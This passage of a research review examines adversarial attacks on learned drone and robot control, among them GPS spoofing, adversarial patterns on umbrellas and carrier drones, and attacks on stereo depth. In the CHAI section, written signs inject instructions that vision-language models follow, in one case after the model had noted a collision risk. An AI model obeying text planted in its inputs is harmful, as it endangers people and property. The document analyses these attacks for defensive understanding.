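
Many attack studies measure only reward. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked policies that drove simulated cars in three tasks: reaching a goal, driving in a circle and pressing buttons. The cars were also supposed to avoid hazards or boundaries. The attack was untargeted and used full knowledge of the policy to alter the sensor readings it received. The table gives the average reward without an attack and the lowest average under the new method.

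| Task | No attack | Under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 20.0 | 23% |
| Circle | 42.1 | 33.4 | 21% |
| Button | 9.1 | 5.4 | 41% |

The paper's headline figure means that the new attack caused a 22% higher reward drop than the best older attack, not that the cars lost 22% of their reward. None of these figures counts collisions. A car that hesitates and reaches fewer goals loses reward, but it might also hit fewer hazards than before. Duan and colleagues wanted to know which attack disrupts a policy most, and reward is a reasonable measure of that but a poor measure of whether the same attack would cause a crash.

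*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring collisions. It simulated delivery drones on two routes that cross and later merge. Each drone observed its own satellite-derived position and the positions its neighbours broadcast, and a learned policy adjusted its speed once a second. At each step, with probability $R$, the simulated attacker replaced the whole observation with a false one. The errors could reach 60 m along each horizontal axis, a limit based on satellite-navigation errors measured in cities.

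A policy with no special training kept near mid-air collisions close to zero until about a quarter of the observations were false. When 95% were false, there were about 18 per simulated episode. The researchers refer to "collision rates" in the abstract, but they counted every approach closer than 100 m. Two small drones 90 m apart would therefore count because they had lost their required separation, even though they were still far from touching.

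The sharp rise probably reflects how often several false observations occur in a row. If each observation is false with probability 0.25, independently of the rest, the chance that any four in a row are all false is 0.4%. At a probability of 0.95, that chance is 81%. A drone that soon receives an accurate observation can correct its speed, but one that receives almost none may not recover in time. This supports the view that an attacker has to sustain the false observations, at least for a policy that acts once a second.

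The simulated attacker had no target. It presented the traffic situation that the policy's value network rated worst, which is not necessarily the one that leads to the most dangerous command. A different choice of false observations might do more harm than these counts suggest. Zongo and colleagues note that their model leaves out an attacker who keeps pushing the reported position in one direction. However, the policy could only change or hold a drone's speed along a fixed route. False observations could not make a drone turn, so an attacker could at most bring together drones whose routes already met.

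### An attack on perceived clearance

Panda and colleagues tested "obstacle-luring spoofing", an attack that sounds much closer to a deliberate collision. Their simulated drone relied on broadcast positions to avoid other aircraft. The attack falsified the drone's own position so that the nearest aircraft appeared farther away than it was. The policy could then do less to avoid that aircraft, and the drone could pass closer to it.

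The researchers limited the size and growth rate of the false displacement to imitate an attacker trying to escape detection. The attack activated only when the drone came near an obstacle. An attacker would therefore need to know where the drone and the other aircraft were, but not how the policy worked internally.

The researchers write that the attack was "designed to distort obstacle perception rather than directly induce mission failure". Most policies still brought the drone to its goal, though some took many more steps. The attack also acted on whichever aircraft was nearest, so even if the drone had hit that aircraft, the collision would not have shown that the attacker could choose a target.

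To measure the effect, Panda and colleagues compared the smallest clearance in the drone's observations with the smallest true clearance. If a drone safely passes another aircraft at a true distance of 5 m while observing a distance of 7 m, the two clearances differ by 2 m. They also differ by 2 m if the drone hits the aircraft while observing a distance of 2 m. The measure confirms that the false position reached the policy's input, but it does not distinguish a safe flight from a crash.

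The same paper includes a simpler attack that shifted the drone's reported position by a constant amount throughout the flight. Even the best of the existing hardened policies reached the goal in only about 20–24% of these flights, while the paper's own hardened policy did so in nearly all of them. A flight counted as a failure if the drone used up its 500 steps before arriving, so the remaining 76–80% is not a collision rate. The researchers also warn that the success rate does not measure safety, so a successful flight may have come dangerously close to another aircraft.

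They do count conflicts when comparing training settings, again under a constant position error. But the penalty for a conflict applies within a buffer around the drone, so a conflict can occur without contact. Both spoofing tests are therefore evidence that the drones performed worse, but not of how often they would have collided.

### Collisions from a false position

Jung and colleagues did report collisions. They trained a policy in AirSim, a flight simulator with realistic scenery, to reach a goal without a map while avoiding obstacles. Every tenth of a second, the policy received a depth image and the distance and direction to the goal, and it set the drone's speed and rate of turn. The attack changed only the drone's estimated position, which in turn changed the distance and direction to the goal that the policy received. The depth image still showed the obstacle accurately.

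In the first test, the attacker could report any position, as if the autopilot never rejected a measurement. The attacker also knew the policy's parameters, the drone's true position and the depth image, and so could work out in advance how the policy would respond to a false position. The researchers argue that someone could estimate the depth image from the drone's position and orientation. Doing so would presumably require a detailed, up-to-date model of the surroundings.

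The results consist of two example paths. The drone reached its goal without the attack, but reversed course and collided when attacked. Jung and colleagues accept that the knowledge an attacker needs makes this attack difficult in practice. Still, the test shows that, for this policy, false goal information could override an accurate depth image.

### How the goal can override the obstacle

A policy needs the distance to its goal as well as the direction. Suppose the depth image shows a wall 10 m ahead. If the goal is 8 m ahead, the drone should fly straight on, because it will stop before it reaches the wall. If the goal is 30 m ahead, behind the wall, the drone should turn. The correct command differs even though the image is the same. A useful policy's response to an obstacle must therefore depend on the goal information, and an attacker who falsifies the position controls that information.

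Now suppose the goal really is behind the wall, but the false position places it in front. Flying on would be correct if the observation were true, but it actually takes the drone towards the wall. As the drone gets closer, the depth image should give it a stronger reason to stop, but a false position that keeps changing can keep the goal apparently within reach. The policy then has to act on a combination of goal and obstacle that it may rarely have met in training, such as a goal just ahead with a wall almost touching the drone, so training gives little assurance about what it will do.

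Another reason, according to Jung and colleagues, is the design of the network. The few numbers about the goal enter in a late layer, which helps training but also gives them a relatively large influence on the command. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not compare networks that combine the inputs in different ways.

This result qualifies the earlier point that a false position might be only a nuisance to a drone with a depth camera. A false position can change how the policy responds to an obstacle, even though it cannot move the obstacle in the depth image. The drift in the pillar flights had no such harmful effect, but it was not chosen to cause a crash.

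### Staying within the autopilot's anomaly check

The second test used a more realistic attacker. PX4 rejects implausible measurements, so reporting a sudden large jump in position would achieve little. Jung and colleagues first used a simulation of PX4 to measure how far false satellite positions could move its position estimate without triggering this check, and found that the estimate would follow a gradual drift. They then returned to AirSim and allowed the attacker to change the policy's position input only at the rate that PX4 had accepted.

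The drone started 100 m from an obstacle. The goal was 50 m beyond the obstacle, on the same line in one layout and 30 m to the side in the other. In both layouts, the drone hit the obstacle when under attack and avoided it otherwise.

The second layout is more informative. In the first, a drone that flies straight ahead hits the obstacle if its avoidance fails. In the second, the straight line from the start to the goal passes about 20 m from the obstacle's given position. Unless the obstacle was very wide, the false position must have drawn the drone towards the obstacle as well as weakening its avoidance. This is some evidence of steering, but it comes from a single example path.

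Jung and colleagues describe their method as sufficient for "reliable collision guidance", but their paper gives two example paths and no success rate over repeated flights. Two paths are not enough to show that the method is reliable, because a method that works in 30% of attempts would still produce two collisions in two attempts 9% of the time.

The two halves of the test also never ran together. PX4 did not fly the drone that collided, and the policy was not flying when PX4 accepted the false positions. In a complete system, the drone's movements under attack would affect the estimator's next predictions, which might make the attack harder to sustain. The estimator might also use other sensors. Most of the pillar flights used no satellite positioning, so false satellite signals would have had no effect on them.

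The paper concludes that this attacker needs to know only the drone's position, but the method also uses the positions of the obstacle and the goal. An outsider could probably find out where a building is, though they may not know where a drone is going. Even the drone's position is hard to obtain, since the attacker has to measure it accurately from outside throughout the approach. Jung and colleagues suggest using radar or visual observation, and call the need for accurate position measurements a fundamental limitation in practice.

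In these simulated tests, the attacks caused a collision. The second attacker aimed at a given obstacle, but the paper mentions only one, on the drone's route or beside it, so hitting it does not show that the attacker could have chosen another.

### The outcome shown in each study

All the tests in this table took place in simulation.

| Study | System attacked | What the researchers measured | Outcome shown |
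|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, timed attack | Atari players | Reward | Worse performance |
| Lin and colleagues, luring attack | Atari players | Similarity of the final screen to a designated one | A designated game state, but no physical collision |
| Duan and colleagues | Cars | Reward | Worse performance |
| Zongo and colleagues | Drone traffic | Approaches closer than 100 m | Worse performance, with lost separation |
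| Panda and colleagues, constant error | Drone among moving obstacles | Reward and arrival within 500 steps | Worse performance |
| Panda and colleagues, obstacle-luring attack | Drone among moving obstacles | Reward, steps and error in clearance | Worse performance |
| Jung and colleagues, any false position | Drone with a depth camera | One example path under attack | Induced collision |
| Jung and colleagues, limited false position | Drone with a depth camera | Two example paths under attack | Induced collision |

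None of these studies examined loss of the aircraft separately. According to Jung and colleagues, most earlier work on spoofing drones' satellite navigation dealt with controllers on simple missions, and aimed to change the drone's course or trigger its failsafe. Those results may be good evidence that spoofing can steer a drone or cause its loss, but they do not involve a learned avoidance policy.

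A limited search of research preprints found no experiment, in simulation or in flight, that clearly showed a chosen collision by a learned avoidance policy. The search did not cover news reports or the wider web, so such an experiment may exist. A convincing experiment would need several comparable objects within the drone's reach, a target selected before each flight, and a count of how often the drone hit that target rather than another object or nothing. It would also need the same flights without an attack, for comparison.

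Flight experiments have gone further with drones that follow a person. Hanfeld and colleagues used printed images carried by a second drone to lead a small drone away from the person it was supposed to follow, and *FlyTrap* (2025) drew commercial camera-tracking drones towards an attacker. Both are evidence that an attacker can steer a drone in a chosen direction. However, a tracking drone is built to move according to where its subject appears to be, so an attacker who controls that appearance can already steer it. An avoidance policy, by contrast, is trained to keep away from the things an attacker would want it to hit.

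## Misleading a drone's camera in the physical world

Someone outside a drone can alter its camera image only by putting something in the camera's view, whereas the attack on Pong changed every pixel. How it appears in the image depends on the drone's position and tilt and on the lighting.

### One pattern for a whole flight

In the worst-case value equation, the attacker picks a new false state at every step. A person who prints a pattern picks once, before the flight. The camera then produces

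$$\hat{o}_t=c(s_t,\,\delta,\,\omega_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the true state, $\delta$ is the pattern, and $\omega_t$ stands for light, weather and other conditions. The attacker controls only $\delta$, and the same $\delta$ has to work in every state the drone passes through.

Through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a board 1 m wide appears 50 pixels wide at 20 m and 200 pixels wide at 5 m, so fine details that matter up close blur together farther away. A board at an angle looks narrower, ink and sunlight shift its colours, and the drone's tilt and vibration rotate and smear the image. These effects can easily be larger than the pixel changes that defeated the Pong player, so a physical pattern has to be strong enough to work despite them.

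Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested how well misleading signs work when the camera's view changes. They inserted written signs into simulated aerial pictures of two rooftops and asked a vision-language model which roof was safe to land on. Signs tailored to a single picture produced the attacker's answer 84% of the time in the pictures they were made for, but only 48% of the time in new ones. Signs designed to work across several pictures produced it 68% of the time in the pictures used to design them and 71% of the time in new ones. An attacker who cannot predict the exact view therefore does better with a sign designed for several pictures.

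The same researchers tried a conventional adversarial patch, a computed image without readable text, on a different model from the one in the sign tests. They had full knowledge of this model. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture produced the unsafe answer 10% of the time. One covering 64% did so 40% of the time, but few attackers could fill that much of a drone's view.

A successful attack in flight also moves the drone, so the pattern may leave the camera's view or appear at a size at which it no longer works. The braking drone had to receive false distances for only a fifth of a second, at the right moment, but an attack that draws a drone across 10 m of open air has to keep working for most of the approach.

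### How a false box draws a tracking drone closer

Many consumer drones can follow a person. The operator marks the person on a screen, and a tracking network finds them in each new image and draws a box around them. According to *FlyTrap*, these drones most commonly keep a steady distance by keeping the box the same size, without measuring the distance itself.

A person of height $H$ at distance $d$ appears $fH/d$ pixels tall, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose the drone starts at distance $d_0$, and something then makes the network draw its box around an area only $r$ times as tall as the person. The height of the box falls to $rfH/d$. The drone flies forward until the box regains its original height of $fH/d_0$, which happens at

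$$d=r\,d_0.$$

A box half as tall as it should be makes the drone halve its distance from the person. The control software works as designed, because the image is the same as if the person had walked away.

If $r$ stays constant, the drone stops at a fixed fraction of its starting distance. For a drone that starts 12 m away to come within 0.5 m of a person, $r$ would have to be 1/24. An attacker could instead make $r$ fall further as the drone approaches. *FlyTrap*, a paper from the University of California, Irvine, includes some patterns designed to do this. The researchers printed the patterns on umbrellas, which the tracked person opens and points at the drone.

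### Trials with full knowledge of the tracker

The main experiments were white-box, meaning the researchers knew everything about the tracking network. They built their own tracking drone and tested four networks from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m. Against two of the networks, they used patterns designed to shrink the box progressively. These brought the drone within 0.5 m in all 14 trials. *FlyTrap* counts this distance as a crash because a person can reach that far with the umbrella. Patterns without the progressive design brought the drone within 6 m in 27 of 28 trials, but never within 0.5 m.

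However, an experimenter carried the drone instead of flying it, for safety and to make distances easier to measure. The experimenter moved it towards the umbrella until the box was back to its original size. Each movement changed the next image, so the test included feedback, but it left out speed, momentum, wind and tilt, and no other sensor could stop the approach. The person and place were also the same as in the videos the researchers had used to make the patterns. The 100% result shows that the box kept shrinking as the camera approached, but it is not a crash rate for drones in flight.

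The researchers tested less favourable conditions on recorded video. They counted the frames in which the network confidently drew a box that was too small and lay inside the umbrella, and averaged the results across strict and lenient definitions of "too small". The progressive patterns averaged 53.6% with familiar people and places and 34.0% when both were new. The average was 4.0% against networks other than the one each pattern was made for.

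These scores understate the effect. A pattern that always shrank the box to exactly half the umbrella's size would score only about 50%, yet it could still pull the drone much closer. The drop to 4.0% is more informative because it means that these patterns depended heavily on knowledge of the particular network. *FlyTrap* argues that an attacker could buy the same model of drone and reverse engineer its tracker, but the researchers did not do this for the commercial drones they tested.

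The patterns' effect also depends on range and angle, though perhaps less than one would expect. The researchers made the patterns from footage taken within 20 m, about the maximum distance at which consumer drones follow people, but some patterns still shrank the box at 30 or 40 m in high-resolution video. In simulated images, the effect changed little when the umbrella pointed up to 10° away from the drone, but was much weaker at 30°.

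### Ten flights with each of three commercial drones

The researchers then flew three commercially available drones without knowing how their trackers worked. The table gives the number of flights in which each drone came within a given distance of the person. They considered 9 m close enough to capture the drone and 6 m close enough to attack its cameras with projected light.

| Drone | Starting distance | Flights | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m (counted as a crash) |
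|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | 10 | already closer | already closer | 6 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | 10 | already closer | already closer | 8 |

A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten repeated tests, so it was the pattern on the umbrella that made them approach. This is good evidence that drones on sale have this weakness and that attackers can sometimes exploit it without inside knowledge.

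The size of the risk is much less certain. With ten flights per drone, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate is 26% to 88% for the Neo and 44% to 97% for the HoverAir. Even the Mini 4 Pro, which never crashed, could have a true rate as high as 31%. The crash count may also include different kinds of contact. *FlyTrap* describes the two small drones rushing towards the person and colliding, but in its demonstration with the HoverAir, the person hit the drone with the umbrella once it was within reach.

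The two main results of *FlyTrap* come from different patterns. In the white-box trials, where the tracker was known, the progressive patterns brought a hand-carried drone all the way in. Only one pattern worked on the commercial drones, whose trackers were unknown, and it was a simpler one without the progressive design. It crashed two drones that started about 2 m away, though it had never brought the drone within 0.5 m in the white-box trials.

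The starting distance may explain much of this. To bring the drone within 0.5 m, the box has to shrink to only a quarter of its proper height from 2 m, but to 1/24 from 12 m. The researchers suspect instead that the smaller drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on whether tracking is still reliable. Both explanations could be right, but the experiment cannot separate them because only one type of drone started from 12 m. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle-avoidance sensors, so it could not check its tracking camera against another sensor. Measuring distance independently would be an obvious remedy.

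### Who gets hit

*FlyTrap* attacked subject tracking, not obstacle avoidance, so these crash counts are weak evidence of how easily someone could make an avoidance policy hit a wall.

The attacker also has very little choice of target, because the drone must already be following them and it flies towards the umbrella they are holding. This is a chosen collision in the narrow sense of the definition, since the attacker selected the umbrella. But a method that draws the drone towards the attacker would be of little use for injuring someone else. It would be more useful for disabling or capturing the drone. *FlyTrap* points out that the attacker may be a person trying to stop a stalker's drone, or a criminal trying to capture a police drone.

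According to DroneXL, the researchers say that the same weakness exists wherever drones track subjects by camera, including in border patrol and police work. That is plausible for drones that infer distance from the size of a bounding box, but the test flights covered only three consumer models. *FlyTrap* mentions a police drone that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 km away, more than a hundred times the longest distance at which the patterns worked.

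The researchers surveyed 200 people in the United States to find out whether the umbrella would arouse suspicion. Participants watched a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a dry day. Most participants (116) did not notice the person, while 19 paid them special attention. Participants then compared the patterned umbrella with eight sold in shops. According to the paper's appendix, ten people (5%) picked the patterned one as the most suspicious, but the main text gives 5.9%.

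The survey supports the claim that a passer-by would probably ignore the umbrella. It is weaker evidence about someone who points an umbrella at a hovering drone, and it did not test whether the drone's operator would notice the approach and take over. During one attack, the Mini 4 Pro's screen showed the tracking box on a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 m/s and descended at 2.5 m/s. An operator who was watching could have seen this mistake, but from 12 m away they would have had only about two seconds to react.

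The researchers notified both manufacturers before they published anything about the attack.

### Patterns carried by another drone

The holder of an umbrella can aim it, but it shows only one pattern. In an earlier paper, *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) proposed giving the attacker more freedom by mounting a printed image on a second drone, which could place it anywhere in the victim's view. They tested the idea on an existing set of images and a publicly available network. The paper's statement that the attacking drone "would be able to gain full control" described a possibility, not a result.

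Later that year, Hanfeld and colleagues demonstrated the method in flight with two drones. The victim was a very small quadrotor that followed a person, using a network that estimated the person's position and orientation from a 160 × 96 pixel image. The attack was white-box, and each pattern and its placement were meant to make the network output a position that the attacker had chosen in advance. The attacking drone carried a pattern on each of two sides and could turn to show either one.

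Carrying the patterns on a second drone gives the attacker some of the freedom of a digital attack. By moving and turning, the second drone can change the false observation during the flight and so correct the victim's course. But it can choose among only a few patterns, because a small drone cannot carry many. The researchers put the limit at four. The method also needs the positions of both drones to work out where the second drone should fly next.

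The attacker could therefore choose, at least roughly, where the victim went, which is more control than *FlyTrap* offers. The method was meant to lead the victim to a position and did not include making it hit anything there. To move from digital tests to real ones, the researchers added 2,116 images from flights in their own laboratory to the 4,028 that came with the network, because they wanted patterns that would tolerate a change of surroundings.

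Patterns can also affect a drone's estimate of its own position. Hanfeld and colleagues describe work by Nemcovsky and colleagues, who put patterns at fixed places to mislead visual odometry. The patterns badly distorted the calculated distance travelled in simulation and in real-world experiments. Such an error would reach an avoidance policy through its goal inputs, as a false satellite position does.

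### Written signs and vision-language models

Text holds up far better than a finely tuned pattern when the viewpoint changes, because text recognition has to work from different angles and in different light. A drone that uses a vision-language model can therefore be vulnerable to an attack that would not affect older networks. In *CHAI*, the attacker puts up a sign with an instruction or a false statement, and the model treats the text as relevant to its decision.

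The attacker in *CHAI* does not know the model's inner workings but can send it many test pictures. Burbano and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the drone's task and the model's standing instructions. They argue that such instructions often leak or appear in product documentation, though this may not be true of every product. Knowing the model's internal parameters did not significantly improve the attack, whereas the progressive patterns in *FlyTrap* mostly failed against unfamiliar networks.

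The main drone test was an emergency landing. The model received a picture of two roofs, one empty and one crowded, and had to choose the safe one. The attacker's sign was on the crowded roof. The table shows how often the model chose that roof.

| Model | Pictures | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Used to design the sign | 0% | 72.75% |
| GPT-4o | New | 0% | 71.38% |
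| InternVL2.5 8B | Used to design the sign | 15.5% | 66.43% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | New | 21.88% | 52.22% |

For the test in the first row, the paper gives a different figure, 68.1%, in its comparison with signs tailored to one picture. Both figures are shares of answers about still pictures, not rates of unsafe landings. The paper reports a total of just over 100 pictures for all its applications, but no separate count for this test. InternVL also made errors without a sign, and on new pictures the sign raised its error rate by about 30 percentage points.

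A second test put the model in a closed loop in AirSim. Without a sign, the simulated drone always landed on the clear roof. When the sign was on the other roof, which was covered in debris, the drone went there in 92% of runs, though the paper does not state how many runs there were. The researchers replayed the same flight path each time, but the drone's height, viewing angle and the light changed along the way. The test shows that the sign's effect can last through an approach, but it covered only one pair of roofs.

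The physical experiment used a small robotic car and printed signs, and no drone flew in any of the tests. GPT-4o gave the attacker's command in 4% of cases without a sign and in 88% or 93% with one, depending on where the sign was. InternVL gave it in 17% of cases without a sign and in 54% or 42% with one, again depending on placement. A printed sign would therefore probably also work on a drone's camera, but a sign on a roof is usually farther from the camera than one in a corridor, and the drone may be moving faster than the car.

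In one case, GPT-4o produced a warning that the car might hit something if it moved forward, followed by an instruction to proceed because of the sign. The model had both recognised the danger and read the sign correctly. *CHAI* is an unusual observation perturbation because the image is accurate and the only false information is in the words. A sharper camera or a better text reader would not help, and might make things worse. Burbano and colleagues think the signs carried over to new pictures more reliably with GPT-4o than with InternVL because GPT-4o recognises text better.

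Holding up a written instruction often failed. In one driving example, two signs had no effect, but a slight change of colour made one of them work with the same words. The models are from 2024, and their successors may respond to such text differently. The results apply most directly to systems in which a model makes a decision in words and other software carries it out. They do not show how such signs would affect a model such as *OpenFlyV2*, which produces waypoints.

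An attacker using this method could choose where the drone landed, but only from the places the model was already considering, and they would need access to one of those places to put up the sign. A landing on a crowded roof could hurt someone, and in that respect the emergency-landing test comes closer to a chosen collision than *FlyTrap* does. But the test measured which roof the drone selected and did not include contact with a person. An actual drone might descend slowly enough for people to move away, or stop when another sensor detected them.

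In another *CHAI* test, a model had to find a particular police car in simulated aerial pictures. A label on a different car made GPT-4o identify that car as the police car in 92% of answers for familiar pictures and 91% for new ones. A drone relying on this answer would follow the wrong vehicle and fail its mission, but the test provides no evidence that it would hit the car.

### Stripes and stereo depth

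The attacks on tracking and on landing decisions leave the drone's measurements of obstacles alone. An attack on stereo depth would affect the avoidance task directly, including policies like the one in the pillar flights. A stereo camera calculates the distance $Z$ from the shift $q$ of an object between its two pictures:

$$Z=\frac{fB}{q}$$

Here $B$ is the distance between the lenses. If the software finds half the true shift, it calculates twice the true distance. To measure the shift, it has to find the same point in both pictures, which is hard when the surface has a repeating pattern. The stripes on a striped fence look alike, so the software may match one stripe to its neighbour and place the fence too near or too far away.

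In September 2026, the University of Florida announced in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* that visual patterns had caused distance errors in every type of stereo system its researchers tested. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, examined several sensors, conventional algorithms and learned models. The team found that a small pattern in the right place could change the calculated distance, and that ordinary repeating surfaces could cause the same error without an attacker.

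The team tested its work in simulation and with a real road vehicle. In the driving example, it projected a pattern onto the back of a car, which made the system in the vehicle behind judge part of that car to be close enough to trigger braking when it was actually farther away. The announcement lists drones among the machines that the same weakness could affect, but it reports no drone flights or success rate and doesn't specify how much an attacker would have to know. The full study is due at a computer security conference in November.

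Overstating the distance to an obstacle is the more dangerous error, as in the braking example, although a drone that swerves because an obstacle seems too near could hit something else. According to the announcement, a pattern can produce either error, but in its driving example the car seemed too near. In 2022, Zhou, Yan and colleagues published an earlier attack on stereo obstacle avoidance in drones and vehicles. It used light to create false obstacles, which would normally make a drone stop or turn away.

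Evidence of the more dangerous error comes from driving. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an object with a texture that made stereo networks blend it into the background. The researchers tested the texture in simulation and on real stereo images, under varying light, weather and viewpoints. It led a complete driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. An attacker using this method would have to cover the obstacle itself, so they would need access to an object already on or near the vehicle's route.

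A repeating pattern alone may not be enough to mislead the network. *DepthVanish* (2025) notes that earlier attacks added repeating noise to the entire image, which nobody could do to a real scene. In its test of a simple repeating pattern confined to a patch, the network calculated a distance of 7.1 m when the true distance was 7 m. This seems to conflict with the Florida finding that a small pattern can work. The results may differ because of the pattern's design and position or the software tested, since a network can sometimes use the area around a patch to find the correct match.

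The drone's motion adds another uncertainty. As the drone approaches a striped surface, the stripes spread out in the image, and the false match may change or disappear. The calculated distance could then jump about, or become correct in time for the drone to brake. But a brief error just when the drone has to start braking could be enough to cause a collision. Only a flight test could show whether a pattern on a real obstacle can cause a large enough error at that moment.

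## Whether learned control is the weak point

A stereo camera that reports a fence at twice its true distance misleads a conventional planner as well as a learned policy. This is a problem for the fourth premise, that learning makes an attack more dangerous. Most of the attack experiments described so far did not include a conventional controller for comparison, so they cannot show whether the attacks worked because the control was learned.

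### Sensor, estimator and policy

A false reading has to get through three parts of a drone before it changes the drone's course. The sensor has to report it, the estimator has to accept it, and the policy has to respond with a harmful command. For small errors, the effects multiply:

$$\Delta a\approx k_\pi\,k_E\,\Delta z$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the error in the sensor's reading, $k_E$ is the share of it that the estimator passes on, and $k_\pi$ is the change in the command per unit of error in the estimate. Suppose a satellite receiver reports a position 10 m off and the estimator passes on 30% of the error, or 3 m. A policy that changes the drone's speed by 0.2 m/s per metre of error will make it fly 0.6 m/s too fast, and a conventional controller half as sensitive will make it fly 0.3 m/s too fast. If the estimator rejects the reading, neither will change the drone's speed.

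Replacing a learned policy with a conventional controller changes only $k_\pi$, so the receiver is no harder to spoof and the estimator is no more likely to reject false measurements.

Drones can also use learning in different parts of their software. *FLYINGTRUST* (2025), a benchmark for quadrotor navigation, distinguishes drones that use it for perception alone, for perception and planning together, or for low-level control. In *FlyTrap*, the umbrella exploited a weakness in the drone's learned tracking, but a simple conventional rule moved the drone forward.

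Learning does give attackers one extra opening, because only a learned component has training data that someone could poison. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) groups attacks by whether they affect the training data, the model or the input. Every controller has inputs, so attacks on the input are not specific to learned control.

### Why learning might make an attack worse

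Anyone can calculate the braking rule's margin, but a network may respond abruptly to a change that looks harmless. *UniAda* (2026) tested end-to-end driving models, which turn a camera image directly into steering and speed commands. Changes too faint for a person to notice caused steering errors above 3.5° on 96.3% of images. This figure is a share of images, so it does not show whether a car would have left its lane. An outsider could also hardly make such faint changes to a real camera's image.

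Conventional planners can also change course abruptly. If a tree is straight ahead, a tiny error may determine whether the planner goes left or right. This is usually harmless because the planner has checked both paths for obstacles, although a drone that kept switching between them could fly into the tree. A network may suddenly change its command without any such check.

Attacks can also transfer from one learned model to another. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) used adversarial patterns to attack models that control robot arms. They needed access to the encoder, which turns pictures and words into numbers, but no knowledge of the rest of the model or the arm. The patterns substantially increased how often simulated robots failed their tasks. Developers often build such models on published vision-language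 models, so an attacker might be able to obtain the encoder even if the finished product is secret.

However, attacks do not transfer reliably. The progressive patterns in *FlyTrap* mostly failed against unfamiliar networks. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that attacks may weaken when transferred between models with different architectures or action representations. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) adds that an attack tailored to one task may require detailed knowledge of that task and its objects. According to *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), most defences are similarly limited and protect only the policy they were optimised for.

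Conventional drones can also share weaknesses. Two drones that run PX4 have much the same estimator, so if one accepts a false position, the other may accept it too.

Another argument against learned control is that it is hard to inspect. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of self-driving systems, attributes the difficulties of end-to-end driving mainly to low interpretability. After a crash, a planner's map can show whether the obstacle was missing or the planner chose a bad path around it, whereas a single network may leave no such record. Without that record, a weakness is harder to find and repair, but the network does not necessarily have more weaknesses.

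The argument most specific to drones comes from Jung and colleagues. Their policy processed the goal and the obstacle in one network, so false goal information could override an accurate depth image. If a conventional planner rules out blocked paths before it uses the goal, a false goal can send the drone to the wrong place, but not through a wall on its map.

This protection depends on the planner and its map. Some planners only penalize nearness to obstacles, and other terms in the objective might outweigh that penalty. A planner that remembers obstacles places them on its map using the drone's estimated position. If that estimate drifts by 1 m after the camera last saw a pillar, the drone may hit the pillar even though the planner left 0.8 m of clearance on the map. A learned policy that reacts only to the current depth image avoids this error, but a false position can still mislead it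 about where its goal is.

### Conventional controllers fail too

The braking drone hit the wall without any learned component, and research on real autopilots also suggests that conventional control is vulnerable to false observations. In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim (2026) report that false inertial readings steered simulated drones with conventional autopilots into a chosen region in 85.1% of trials. They assume an attacker can inject the readings, and they call the result an upper bound, not a complete physical demonstration. The autopilots had this weakness even though their design is conventional and their code is open to public inspection.

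A mathematically well-understood controller, with an explicit model and a known objective, can still respond badly to false inputs. In *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022) attacked a linear quadratic regulator and a model predictive controller, which both choose commands by minimising an explicit cost. Falsified forecasts of electricity demand raised the cost of controlling a battery by 8,500%, though that figure does not measure how often a drone would crash.

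Learned controllers may have an advantage when sensor readings are noisy. The learned policies tested by Jamwal and Chebrolu completed more flights than conventional controllers under random visual errors. *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control* (2020) also favoured reinforcement learning for systems with sensor noise. Neither result covers errors chosen by an attacker.

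### A fair comparison

The deciding experiment would fly a learned policy and a conventional planner along the same route, with the same aircraft, sensors, estimator and speed, and give both the same false input. It would also need the same flights without an attack. The result of interest is how much more the attack raises one collision rate than the other:

$$D=\bigl(p_L^{\text{attack}}-p_L^{\text{clean}}\bigr)-\bigl(p_C^{\text{attack}}-p_C^{\text{clean}}\bigr)$$

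Here $p$ is the collision rate, $L$ is the learned policy and $C$ is the conventional planner. Suppose the attack raises the learned policy's rate from 2% to 40% and the planner's from 10% to 45%. The increases are 38 and 35 percentage points, so $D$ is 3 points. With 100 flights in each of the four conditions, the 95% margin of error on $D$ would be about 15 points, so the experiment would not show that learning made any difference.

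Testing both controllers with the same false input is only partly fair. An image designed to fool the policy may have no effect on the planner simply because it wasn't designed for the planner. A second test should therefore use the most damaging input researchers can find for each controller, within the same limits.

The experiment would also need several controllers of each type. If it compared only one policy with one planner, other differences between them could explain the result. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) has this limitation. It compared three ways of building reasoning into vision-language-action models, with one model for each, and it lists differences in size, training data and other features as possible explanations for its results.

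A limited search of research preprints found no study that compared learned and conventional drone control under deliberate attack, though one may exist. Flight tests suitable for such a study already exist, but they don't include an attack. *FlightBench* (2024) ran three learned methods and three optimisation-based planners on the same simulated courses. In its forest test, the three methods in each group had success rates of 90%, 90% and 100%. *PILOT* reported more successful flights and larger clearances for its learned policy than for EGO-Planner, a conventional planner that placed more weight on efficient paths. But according to *FLYINGTRUST*, developers of both types mostly test under simplified or idealised conditions.

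### Noisy depth in a learned policy and two planners

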